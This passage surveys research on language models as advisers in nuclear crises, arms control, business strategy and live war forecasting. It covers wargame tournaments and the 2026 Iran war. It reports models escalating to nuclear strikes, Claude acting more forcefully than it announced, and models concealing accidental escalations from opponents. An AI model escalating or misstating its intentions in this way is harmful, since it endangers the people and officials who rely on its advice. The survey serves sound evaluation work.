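In the arms-control scenarios, the models decided whether a country should accept an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM declined most often, in 72% of answers, followed by Gemini at 69%, while ERNIE and GPT accepted more often than not. Gemini was also the most likely to avoid escalation, so it seems to have favoured leaving things as they were. In the Cold War example, such an adviser would not have started a war in 1988, but it might have told Washington to ignore Gorbachev. GLM was more like a forceful adviser, because it chose nuclear options most often and cooperation least often.

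But these refusal rates are probably too high. Every arms-control prompt included a sentence attributed to local officials or analysts, so there was no version without one for comparison. In the published example, about a treaty to ban nuclear tests, that sentence warned of possible advantages to rival states. The models also had to either accept or refuse the terms outright. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as real negotiators usually would. Many of the refusals may have been objections to the particular terms, and a choice between two options cannot separate these from a general reluctance to settle.

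An earlier CSIS study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), found models much more willing to cooperate. It tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios. For each of the five countries it examined most closely, every model recommended cooperation more than 75% of the time. But that set included matters such as a trade agreement on cars, in which the risk of trusting a rival is smaller than in arms control. The options offered also affected the recommendations. Every model chose the most extensive form of intervention in a foreign crisis less often when a limited form was available than when the only alternative was to do nothing.

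### Advice under equal odds

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found a much weaker preference for escalation than Touchent did. Payne tested prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Five models advised a state on three crises described in English: a clash at sea, a border dispute and a blocked trade route. Negotiating brought a certain gain of 0.5 points, matching the rival's move brought a 50% chance of 1 point, and escalating brought a 25% chance of 2 points, so each option was worth 0.5 points on average.

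The models chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. They mostly negotiated when the scenario described a chance to gain. When the same numbers described a loss to prevent, they more often chose the middle option, which was to match the rival's move. In the border dispute, the share of decisions to match rose from 32.5% to 74.8%. The clash at sea produced a similar shift, from 45% to 75%, but the trade dispute did not.

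An opening to press an advantage is a chance to gain, and in the two military crises these models were more careful with a chance to gain than with a threatened loss. Similarly, the Claude and Gemini models in Touchent's game mostly launched more often when Alpha was behind. These results suggest that the window argument is more dangerous when it warns of a loss ("we will lose what we have unless we act now"), as declining states have argued, than when it promises a gain ("we can win more if we act now"). Neither study tested those two sentences directly.

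The options had equal averages but were not equally good, because a war can do harm beyond the loss of territory. After working out that the averages were the same, OpenAI's o3 listed possible casualties, sanctions and damage to alliances. Avoiding escalation was a reasonable choice under these conditions, so the study does not show that the models were too cautious. When Payne gave o3 and GPT-4o the same problem in mathematical notation, without any story, both were indifferent between the options every time.

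The models' caution also depended on the setting. In a sports scenario with the same odds, where a team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, they chose the riskiest play in 86% of decisions. Language mattered again, as the models escalated 12 times in about 245 decisions in a French version of the border dispute but never in the English version. But Touchent found that French made Claude Sonnet less likely to launch, so these studies do not support a simple rule about which language makes a model more aggressive.

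The odds may explain why Payne's result differs from Touchent's. Payne's escalation would fail three times out of four, whereas Touchent's strike was certain to succeed. Chupilkin's GPT-4o mini also responded strongly to the chance of victory. The models may be avoiding the risk of failure more than attack itself. If so, a structural break is most dangerous when it leaves a forecast too favourable, because the perceived risk is the main thing holding the models back. This is a guess, since the three studies used different models and questions. In Payne's later tournament of nuclear crises, described in the next section, models that played over many turns showed much less restraint.

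### Business advice that hardly changes with the business

Researchers have tested whether models' business advice responds to the situation at all. Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, describes experiments in which leading models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable strategies, "regardless of context". Levina, a professor at New York University, and two colleagues call such advice "trendslop".

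According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, the researchers ran seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, through about 15,000 simulations. Each prompt asked for a choice between two strategies in a common dilemma, such as pursuing short-term or long-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them. The models' choices usually clustered on one side, often even after the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons first. The choices should have varied more if they had depended on each company's details. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly.

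A model with this habit would give poor advice after a structural break, because its recommendation would not change with the situation. According to Rogelberg, the models favoured long-term thinking and using technology to assist workers. An adviser that always prefers the long term may tell a company to pass up a brief opportunity that it should take, which is the opposite of a bias towards pressing an advantage. However, the researchers did not vary how long an opportunity would last.

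Uniform advice can be correct if most companies should do the same thing. A stronger test would use cases in which the facts clearly favour the unfashionable option, such as a firm that will run out of cash in a month unless it raises short-term revenue. Some models do respond to context in some fields. In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-4o mini's average score ranged from 10 for the least favourable combination of facts to 84 for the most favourable. Those prompts listed the decisive facts in a few lines, with numbers. Decision support in practice is closer to giving a model a long description of a company, where the facts that matter may be harder to find.

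### What a choice from a menu can establish

Researchers can repeat a single question thousands of times with one detail changed. This is seldom possible in a wargame, because an early difference changes every later turn.

The models' answers depend heavily on wording, however. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 82 models on a group decision that set each member's own risk against the common interest. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of answers under one wording and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. A researcher who used only one wording would have misjudged the models' general tendencies. A change in answers when a window closes is therefore convincing only if it appears under several descriptions of the same facts.

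Menus can also hide the advice a model would otherwise give. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, models chose "None of the above" in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. The proposals they wrote instead mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Two experts coded these proposals and could usually find a listed option that came close. The menu therefore captured the general direction of the advice fairly well but left out the conditions, which often determine whether a ceasefire or an attack is wise.

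None of these experiments compares an opening to attack with an equally good opening to settle, though such a test would be easy to build. Suppose an attack and a ceasefire each have a 60% chance of success, gaining 10 if they succeed and losing 30 if they fail, while holding back loses nothing now or later. Each option then loses 6 on average, so the right advice is to decline both, whether or not the window is closing. If adding "closing soon" made a model recommend only the attack, that would show a bias towards pressing an advantage, while recommending both would show that deadlines make it too willing to act. If the chance of success were 90%, each option would gain 6 on average, and a model that recommended the attack but rejected the ceasefire would again show a bias towards pressing an advantage.

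That test would still give the model a forecast. To find out what happens when precedent fails, researchers would have to replace the stated probability in the prompt with a record of past cases and news of a change, such as a new government on the other side or a new weapon. They could then ask for both a probability and a recommendation and see which went wrong.

Single-decision experiments also usually leave out future dealings with the opponent. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played a repeated game in which they could go to war. War broke out in 65% of the 80 games in the basic version, and in all 80 when the players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Players who know when a game will end eventually reach a point where restraint can bring them nothing in return. A one-shot question puts the model at that point unless the prompt describes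 what will follow, so these experiments may overstate how readily a model would attack an opponent it has to keep dealing with.

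## Wargames: how models behave over many turns of a crisis

In a wargame the opponent responds, so a model that attacks on one turn faces the result on the next. Restraint can lead to a better outcome later, or it can encourage the other side to take advantage.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one language model at a time play all eight countries in a 14-day crisis. Each country chose up to three actions a day from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Among the four models with safety tuning, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up 7%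 of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without such tuning.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. An earlier version of the study had 107 experts, and the simulated players in the later version still draw on the backgrounds of those 107. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference.

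Halfway through that game, a new American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Of the expert teams that had begun cautiously, 65% then responded aggressively, compared with 73% to 86% of the simulated teams, depending on the model. The margins of error are wide, and all these models are long out of date.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta had a much larger army.

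On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the turn was over.

The menu had 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war to nuclear signalling, limited nuclear strikes, threats against cities and all-out nuclear war. For the analysis, Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game outright, and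 otherwise the side ahead at the end won.

In 95% of the games, at least one side went as far as limited nuclear use (450) or beyond. This figure made headlines, but it overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. It includes two kinds of threat that rank above a limited strike, so a side could reach that level without firing anything. It also counts games rather than decisions, and the two players made about 31 decisions between them in each game. Payne lists 28 actions that reached that level and were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that far on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 decisions, or 11%. Jensen and colleagues, who tested single decisions, found nuclear use in fewer than 2% of any model's answers. The tournament probably made models more aggressive, but by much less than a comparison of 95% with 2% suggests.

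Some of the escalation was accidental. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that Payne's program would replace the choice with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. At 10% a turn, a model that chose such actions on ten turns had a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another.

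Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and their opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Each side therefore forecast the other's behavior from a record that included actions nobody had chosen.

### Why no model conceded

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, which included an option to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which happened in about 7% of decisions. When models de-escalated, they attacked less but made no concessions.

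Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules are a simpler explanation. A side that conceded while its opponent fought would lose more territory than with any other choice. The game also could not end in an agreement, only when one side led by five points, one side surrendered, both chose all-out nuclear war, or time ran out. Proposing a ceasefire therefore risked territory for little possible gain, so the result is weak evidence of how these models would respond to a real chance to settle. In the arms-control scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 accepted more than half the time.

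The rules also favoured pressing an advantage. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, so a leading player had good reason to finish quickly. Payne observes that models usually kept escalating and seldom stopped to secure their gains. In one exception, Claude led by 2.28 points and kept up conventional attacks without nuclear signalling, in order to "press the advantage without overreaching".

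Nuclear pressure rarely made an opponent back down. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side lowered its own level on the next turn in 25% of 268 cases. Payne gives no comparable figure for turns without nuclear pressure, so it is unclear whether the pressure made opponents more defiant or had no effect.

Restraint could last if both sides practised it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, and hardly any territory changed hands. Two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns, after one threatened the other's cities.

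### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In those games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models, and its most forceful action per game had a median score of 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons. The other twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight, and the median rose to 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of its six with a deadline, although its median peak stayed at about 850.

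With only twelve games, a gap as large as the one between 0% and 75% would appear by chance about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. Weaker opponents do not explain the change, because GPT-5.2 went from three losses to three wins against Claude alone. Accidents explain only a little of it. The median falls from 900 to about 790 if the two games that ended in accidental all-out war are counted by what GPT-5.2 chose.

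The table shows how far GPT-5.2 went in each type of crisis, with those accidents included.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the briefing put at stake | GPT-5.2's highest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | The trust of allies | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | Standing as a rising or declining power | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | A whole mining concession | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | A strategic territory | 850–950 |
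| Regime survival | 20 turns | The survival of the government | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | The survival of the nation | 950–1,000 |

Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the accompanying story. Both survival scenarios had deadlines, and neither open-ended scenario was about survival. The resource race is the most useful case because it had a deadline but no threat to the nation's existence. GPT-5.2 did not escalate as far there as in the other deadline games, but it escalated at least as far as in any game without a deadline. Frightening language alone probably does not explain the escalation, since it had only a small effect on GPT-5.2 in the single decisions that Jensen and colleagues studied. Payne mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario as long as the game did not enforce the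 deadline. This would be the ideal comparison, but Payne gives no figures.

A deadline that ends the game also removes a reason for restraint, because the opponent has no further turn in which to retaliate. On the last turn of one resource race, GPT-5.2 was behind and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Like the one-shot questions, such games may exaggerate how readily a model would attack in a real crisis, where the enemy could still retaliate after a deadline such as the expiry of a mining permit.

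In that game GPT-5.2 escalated because it was losing, so it had no advantage to press. This fits the single-decision experiments in which several models took more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

### A record of restraint that stopped holding

GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to anticipate the change. In a standoff with a 12-turn deadline, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won by a knockout.

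Gemini made a similar mistake in a game about the survival of its government. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 had mostly threatened more than it did. On turn 18, for example, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional attack. Gemini noted the pattern and forecast an all-out conventional offensive for turn 19, one turn before the deadline. GPT-5.2 instead chose tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then escalated to all-out war. This time GPT-5.2 had announced what it chose to do, but Gemini could not see the announcement until the turn was over.

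Like the opponent in Axelrod's model, GPT-5.2 may have followed one rule throughout: hold back while there is time to recover, and escalate when there is none. To its opponents, this looked like a structural break. The right reference class for turn 19 was the last turns of a game that GPT-5.2 is losing, and the record contained no such cases. The opposing models could still have inferred the danger, since both sides knew the deadline and the score.

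They came close to doing so. Claude wrote that "desperation may override those constraints" on nuclear use. In another game, Gemini suggested that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf might conceal preparations for a real strategic strike, but still forecast only a threat. Payne concludes that the models could identify a risk without building it into their forecasts. The format of the forecasts may partly explain this, because each model had to name a single action and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. If a model gave restraint a 70% chance and a nuclear strike 30%, restraint was the correct answer, even though a player in the lead should have prepared for the strike.

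Claude could mislead opponents in the same way, because they could learn to trust it in the early turns, when the least was at stake. Its actions below 200 on Payne's scale matched its announcements 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions were more forceful than it had announced.

As with the cyclone forecasts, average scores hid the problem. Claude was the best forecaster in the tournament, with 66% of its forecasts within 50 points of what the opponent did. Only 6% were too low by 200 points or more, but the forecast in the standoff was one of them.

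### Where the closing window came from

Payne reports that the argument "this opportunity may not come again" appeared in every power-transition game, as did arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted. At most six of the 21 games were of this type. Payne takes the finding as support for the theory that shifts in power make states take risks, and says the models reasoned spontaneously about windows of opportunity.

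The models were repeating and developing an argument that Payne had supplied. Playing the rising power, Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states" that the opportunity may not come again, and in a later turn it attributed the phrase to "the instruction". The scenario texts in Payne's appendix express the same idea in different words. The rising power's text includes the line "This is your moment to challenge the established order" and warns that failure will confirm its "continued subordination". Repeating and developing a supplied argument is worrying in an adviser, because an official who already believes in a window of opportunity will probably mention it in the prompt. But it is little evidence that a model would identify a window that nobody had pointed out.

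These games also don't measure how much the window changed the models' choices, because Payne ran no version without it. Chupilkin did vary the window and found almost no effect on GPT-4o mini.

The first-strike scenario gave the player even more direct reasons to attack. The player read that the enemy might launch within hours, that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", that hesitation would mean annihilation, and that the window for acting first was "closing rapidly". If all of this were true, striking first could well be the right advice. A model's decision to attack may therefore have come from a tendency toward aggression or simply from treating the briefing as accurate.

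Gemini accepted the premise in one game and launched an all-out nuclear war by turn 4. In a different game, Claude noticed that confidence in its intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps", began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and eventually won. If real windows are as rare as Van Evera thinks, an adviser's readiness to question the briefing is worth more than its skill at exploiting a window.

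### Three explanations for the escalation

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models themselves. Developers tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Payne suggests that this gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which only the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. Even when it used nuclear weapons, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". The best evidence that the choice of model matters comes from the alliance crisis, where two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. Differences between models explain why some escalated more than others, but not why escalation was so common overall. Payne also had no access to GPT-5.2's training and could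 not directly test whether human feedback caused its restraint.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the texts models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, while few writers have explained how to end a war after limited nuclear use, or how to live with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint and ways out of a crisis, partly because future models will learn from what they write. They also argue that games between models reveal little about how human leaders would behave.

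This explanation is plausible but largely untested. The longer version of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had already proposed it and called for experiments. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base offers some support. That model was trained on text without later safety tuning, and it used nuclear weapons far more often than the tuned models did, justifying one strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Perhaps models learn this tendency from the text and tuning suppresses it. But a model without tuning also follows instructions poorly, so some of its strikes may have been closer to random than strategic.

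League and Dawson suspect that the goals a game gives its players influence whether they escalate. They ran three nuclear crisis games between two countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first, the AI players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

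League and Dawson ran each game only a few times and say they cannot identify the cause. With three runs of each kind, even a complete reversal, from no nuclear wars to three, would arise by chance 10% of the time. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. This difference may have mattered as much as the goals, because a player who can write "we propose joint patrols of the border" has ways out of a crisis that a list of 30 actions does not offer.

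Older experiments give the goals explanation mixed support. In one variation of their game, Rivera and colleagues removed the countries' goals but kept their histories. Average escalation did not change significantly for any model, but GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent or nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no such drop, but they had taken very few of these actions to begin with. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without three ranked priorities from the president: to protect American troops, to limit damage to the fleet, and to avoid escalation. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. A goal can apparently make a model more forceful even when it also has instructions to avoid escalation.

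Goals cannot be the whole explanation either. GPT-5.2 stayed fairly restrained in the power-transition games, although the briefing urged one side to seize its moment and the other to defend its position. The three explanations are compatible. Training texts could supply the escalatory moves, tuning could determine how readily a model uses them, and a goal could prompt it to do so.

If goals turn out to be the main cause, the earlier studies measured the design of their games more than the models. Users of decision support would still face the danger, because a commander who asks for a plan normally says what the plan should achieve. But they would know to look for it in the goals they state.

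### An experiment that could decide

League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one scenario and one fixed version of a single model, so that a developer's update cannot change the results midway. Half the games would offer a menu of moves, and the other half would let the players write their own. Within each half, some players would receive a goal and the others would set their own.

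If goals cause the escalation, it should be common in both groups with an assigned goal and rare in both groups without one. If the menu causes it, games with a menu should escalate with or without an assigned goal. The two together might matter more than either alone, which comparing all four groups would show. With 300 games, the experiment could easily detect a difference between nuclear use in 40% of games and in 60%.

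Escalation in all four groups would suggest that the model is the cause, but it would not settle Payne's dispute with Panda and Reddie, because every game would use a model trained on the same texts and tuned in the same way. Comparing a model before and after its safety tuning would help to separate the effects of the texts from those of the tuning. The most direct test would be to train models on different texts, as Sun and colleagues did with weather data, but this would cost far more.

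Two additions would make the experiment more useful for decision support. One is to run every version with and without a deadline, keeping the story the same, which would resolve the main uncertainty in Payne's results. The other is to give some players a peaceful goal, such as a lasting ceasefire, in a game that can end in an agreement. This would show whether a model that escalates is following its instruction to win or has a bias toward escalation that persists even when its goal is a ceasefire.

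### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Users may be able to reduce escalation without knowing its cause. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried changes that need no technical skill. One lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The average escalation score counts each peaceful action as −2 and each nuclear strike as 60, with other actions in between.

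| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked best and eliminated nuclear strikes. The summary of research did far less, although it gave the model the kind of advice that Panda and Reddie find scarce in training texts. A few lines in a prompt cannot replace years of different writing in the training data, but the contrast suggests that the task a model receives can matter more than the accompanying information.

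Lowering the temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answers, which removes rare extreme choices. But if the most likely answer were an attack, a low temperature would make the model recommend it more consistently.

None of the changes stopped escalation completely. On the last day of the game, the escalation score was 11.1 without any change and still 6.5 with the request to think about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten simulations for each change, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player but lost every match against another model. It would have ranked as the best adviser on a test that measured only escalation.

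## Live forecasting: models facing events after their training

Wargame crises are invented, so nobody can check whether a model's expectations about them were accurate. Real events allow that check if the model doesn't already know how they ended. A model trained on text from 2023, for example, may answer from memory when asked about the weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Testing how a model handles something new therefore requires events from after its training cutoff, the date its training data end.

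Outcomes can leak into a test even when researchers choose events that seem to have happened after the model's training. Many developers don't disclose exact training cutoffs, and search tools sometimes return articles published after the researcher's date limit. People who write questions after the event may also choose them with hindsight. The strictest tests, such as ForecastBench, therefore use questions about events that have not happened yet.

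### Five models in the first week of a war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested five models on the opening days of the war because it began after the models' training cutoffs. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including Iran's first retaliation, a halt to gas production in Qatar and the choice of a new supreme leader. For each moment they collected the articles that 12 news outlets had published by then. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and they dropped the oldest articles once it exceeded 480,000 characters. Each model then answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes, giving one probability for each question.

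Each answer's score is 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing in mid-March and 0 otherwise. Always answering 50% would score 0.50.

| Theme | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
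| Spread to other countries | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Economic effects | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Political signals | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The models did best on economic effects, where one step leads fairly predictably to the next. For example, if Qatar stops exporting gas, Asian and European buyers bid against each other and prices rise. The models did worse on government decisions. On average, they gave an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done by mid-March.

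Questions about peace were also hard. On 6 March, after Iran apologised to its neighbours, the models averaged 0.55 on whether Iran would seek talks, hardly better than a coin toss. Their probabilities on that question differed by up to 55 percentage points.

The ranking of the models means little, because this score rewards exaggeration. Suppose an event is 70% likely. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% will score 0.70. The Brier score described in the first section does not have this flaw. GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because its forecasts were more cautious, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the models this way. Many questions were also about events that did happen, such as Iranian retaliation, so a model that tended to predict yes had an advantage.

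#### Contradictory answers and a rejected precedent

On 27 February, the day before the attack, the models put the chance of American strikes on Iran at between 75% and 90%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both put it at 75%, but when asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, they gave that a 60% and 65% chance respectively. These answers are hard to reconcile, and an official who asked only one of the questions would have expected talks or war depending on which it was. Asking about the same decision from both sides is an easy way to catch such inconsistencies.

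The most relevant precedent was the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, when Iran answered American strikes weakly and with advance warning. Several models wrote that this precedent no longer applied. Claude's reasoning was that surviving one American attack had freed Iran's leaders from their fear of total war, and it forecast a much larger response. Li and colleagues describe this as overcoming historical bias.

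It is one of the few recorded cases of a model correctly setting aside a precedent in a real crisis. However, the argument came from news articles in the prompt, one of which Claude quoted. Similarly, the briefing in Payne's wargames supplied the argument about a closing window that the models then developed. Picking out a good argument from hundreds of articles is useful, but the model may pick out a bad one just as readily, and a single case can't show how well it tells them apart.

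Some of the articles also seem to have contained later news. When asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate, Claude named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, although the study's timeline dates his selection to 3 March. It also described Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries as having already taken place, so its 95% estimate partly reflected something that had already happened. News sites often update a page under its original date, which may explain the leak. The other four models received the same articles but answered as if even the American attack had not yet happened. The leak may have raised some scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

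Qwen3.5 had a different problem with the same question. Its reasoning first described the articles as "simulated future news from 2026", then included a reminder to treat them as current reality instead of fiction. Its final forecast was a 90% chance of retaliation, so the initial mistake did no harm. But a model that continued to treat the news as simulated might advise on a real attack as if it were an exercise.

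### Forecasts of how the war would end

At each moment, Li and colleagues also asked the models how and when the conflict was most likely to wind down. Before the first strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement, even though they gave high probabilities to an attack. The table summarises how their predictions changed.

| Model | 27–28 February | 1–3 March | 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
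| GPT-5.4 | Some easing in 1–4 weeks, interim deal in 1–3 months | Informal pause in 1–3 weeks | First real easing in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Pause in 3–8 weeks, early talks in 3–6 months | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Decisive phase of 2–4 weeks | End of intense combat in 4–8 weeks | Intense pressure for 4–8 weeks, end of hostilities in 3–6 months |
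| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | Easing in 2–6 weeks | Pause in 4–8 weeks | Easing in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

The United States and Iran agreed on a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, between five and six weeks after the war began. The forecasts of a pause in four to eight weeks were right, and GPT-5.4's were somewhat early. The models were less accurate about later events. Both governments signed a memorandum and began talks on a final settlement in June, but fighting resumed on 8 July. On 3 August, ABC News's *Iran live updates* (Brennan, 2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes and that only 20 ships had crossed the Strait of Hormuz that weekend. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported the same month that neither of the two major diplomatic efforts since February had led to a lasting agreement.

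The war was still going on in December. According to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), President Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to force an end to the American naval blockade. According to the headline of CBS News' *Live Updates* three days later, Iran was doubling down on its demands and Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense". Gemini's forecast that hostilities would end within three to six months was therefore wrong. The forecasts of a frozen conflict were closer but not quite accurate, because the war still involved tankers, mines and a blockade.

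In their answers of 6 March, the models generally distinguished a fragile pause, which they predicted within weeks, from a durable settlement, which they predicted could take months or years. These forecasts were considerably better than those of a week earlier. But they had changed only as the news got worse, and one war is not enough evidence to tell whether the models would have recognised a real peace as quickly.

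Li and colleagues did not ask the models for advice, but the difference between the two time scales would have mattered a great deal to anyone making a decision. Suppose a country that imports oil through the strait had three months of reserves. If its government had planned around the expected pause, it might have judged the reserves sufficient. The country would still have run short, even with a correct forecast of the pause, because the ceasefire did not restore normal shipping.

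### Forecasting a country by its reputation

Iran received heavy news coverage, but most conflicts receive far less. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted 0.29 English-language news articles per conflict event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel between 2020 and early 2026. Nemkova sorted 22 countries into three groups by this ratio and tested whether models could predict worsening violence, defined as deaths over 30 days exceeding 130% of their recent level.

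The two models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, were already old by 2026. They received only the country's name and the dates. Nemkova compared them with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns a few numbers into a probability. The regression received eleven facts about the preceding 30 days, such as the number of deaths and whether violence was rising, but not the country's name. All three forecast the same 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations.

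In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. In the four with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of 120 cases and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models categorise conflicts rather than forecast them.

The table gives the results for all 22 countries. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of escalations caught, and a perfect score is 1. The counts are calculated from Nemkova's published rates.

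| Forecaster | Escalations caught (of 132) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 78 | 178 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 | 110 | 346 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 205 | 0.33 |
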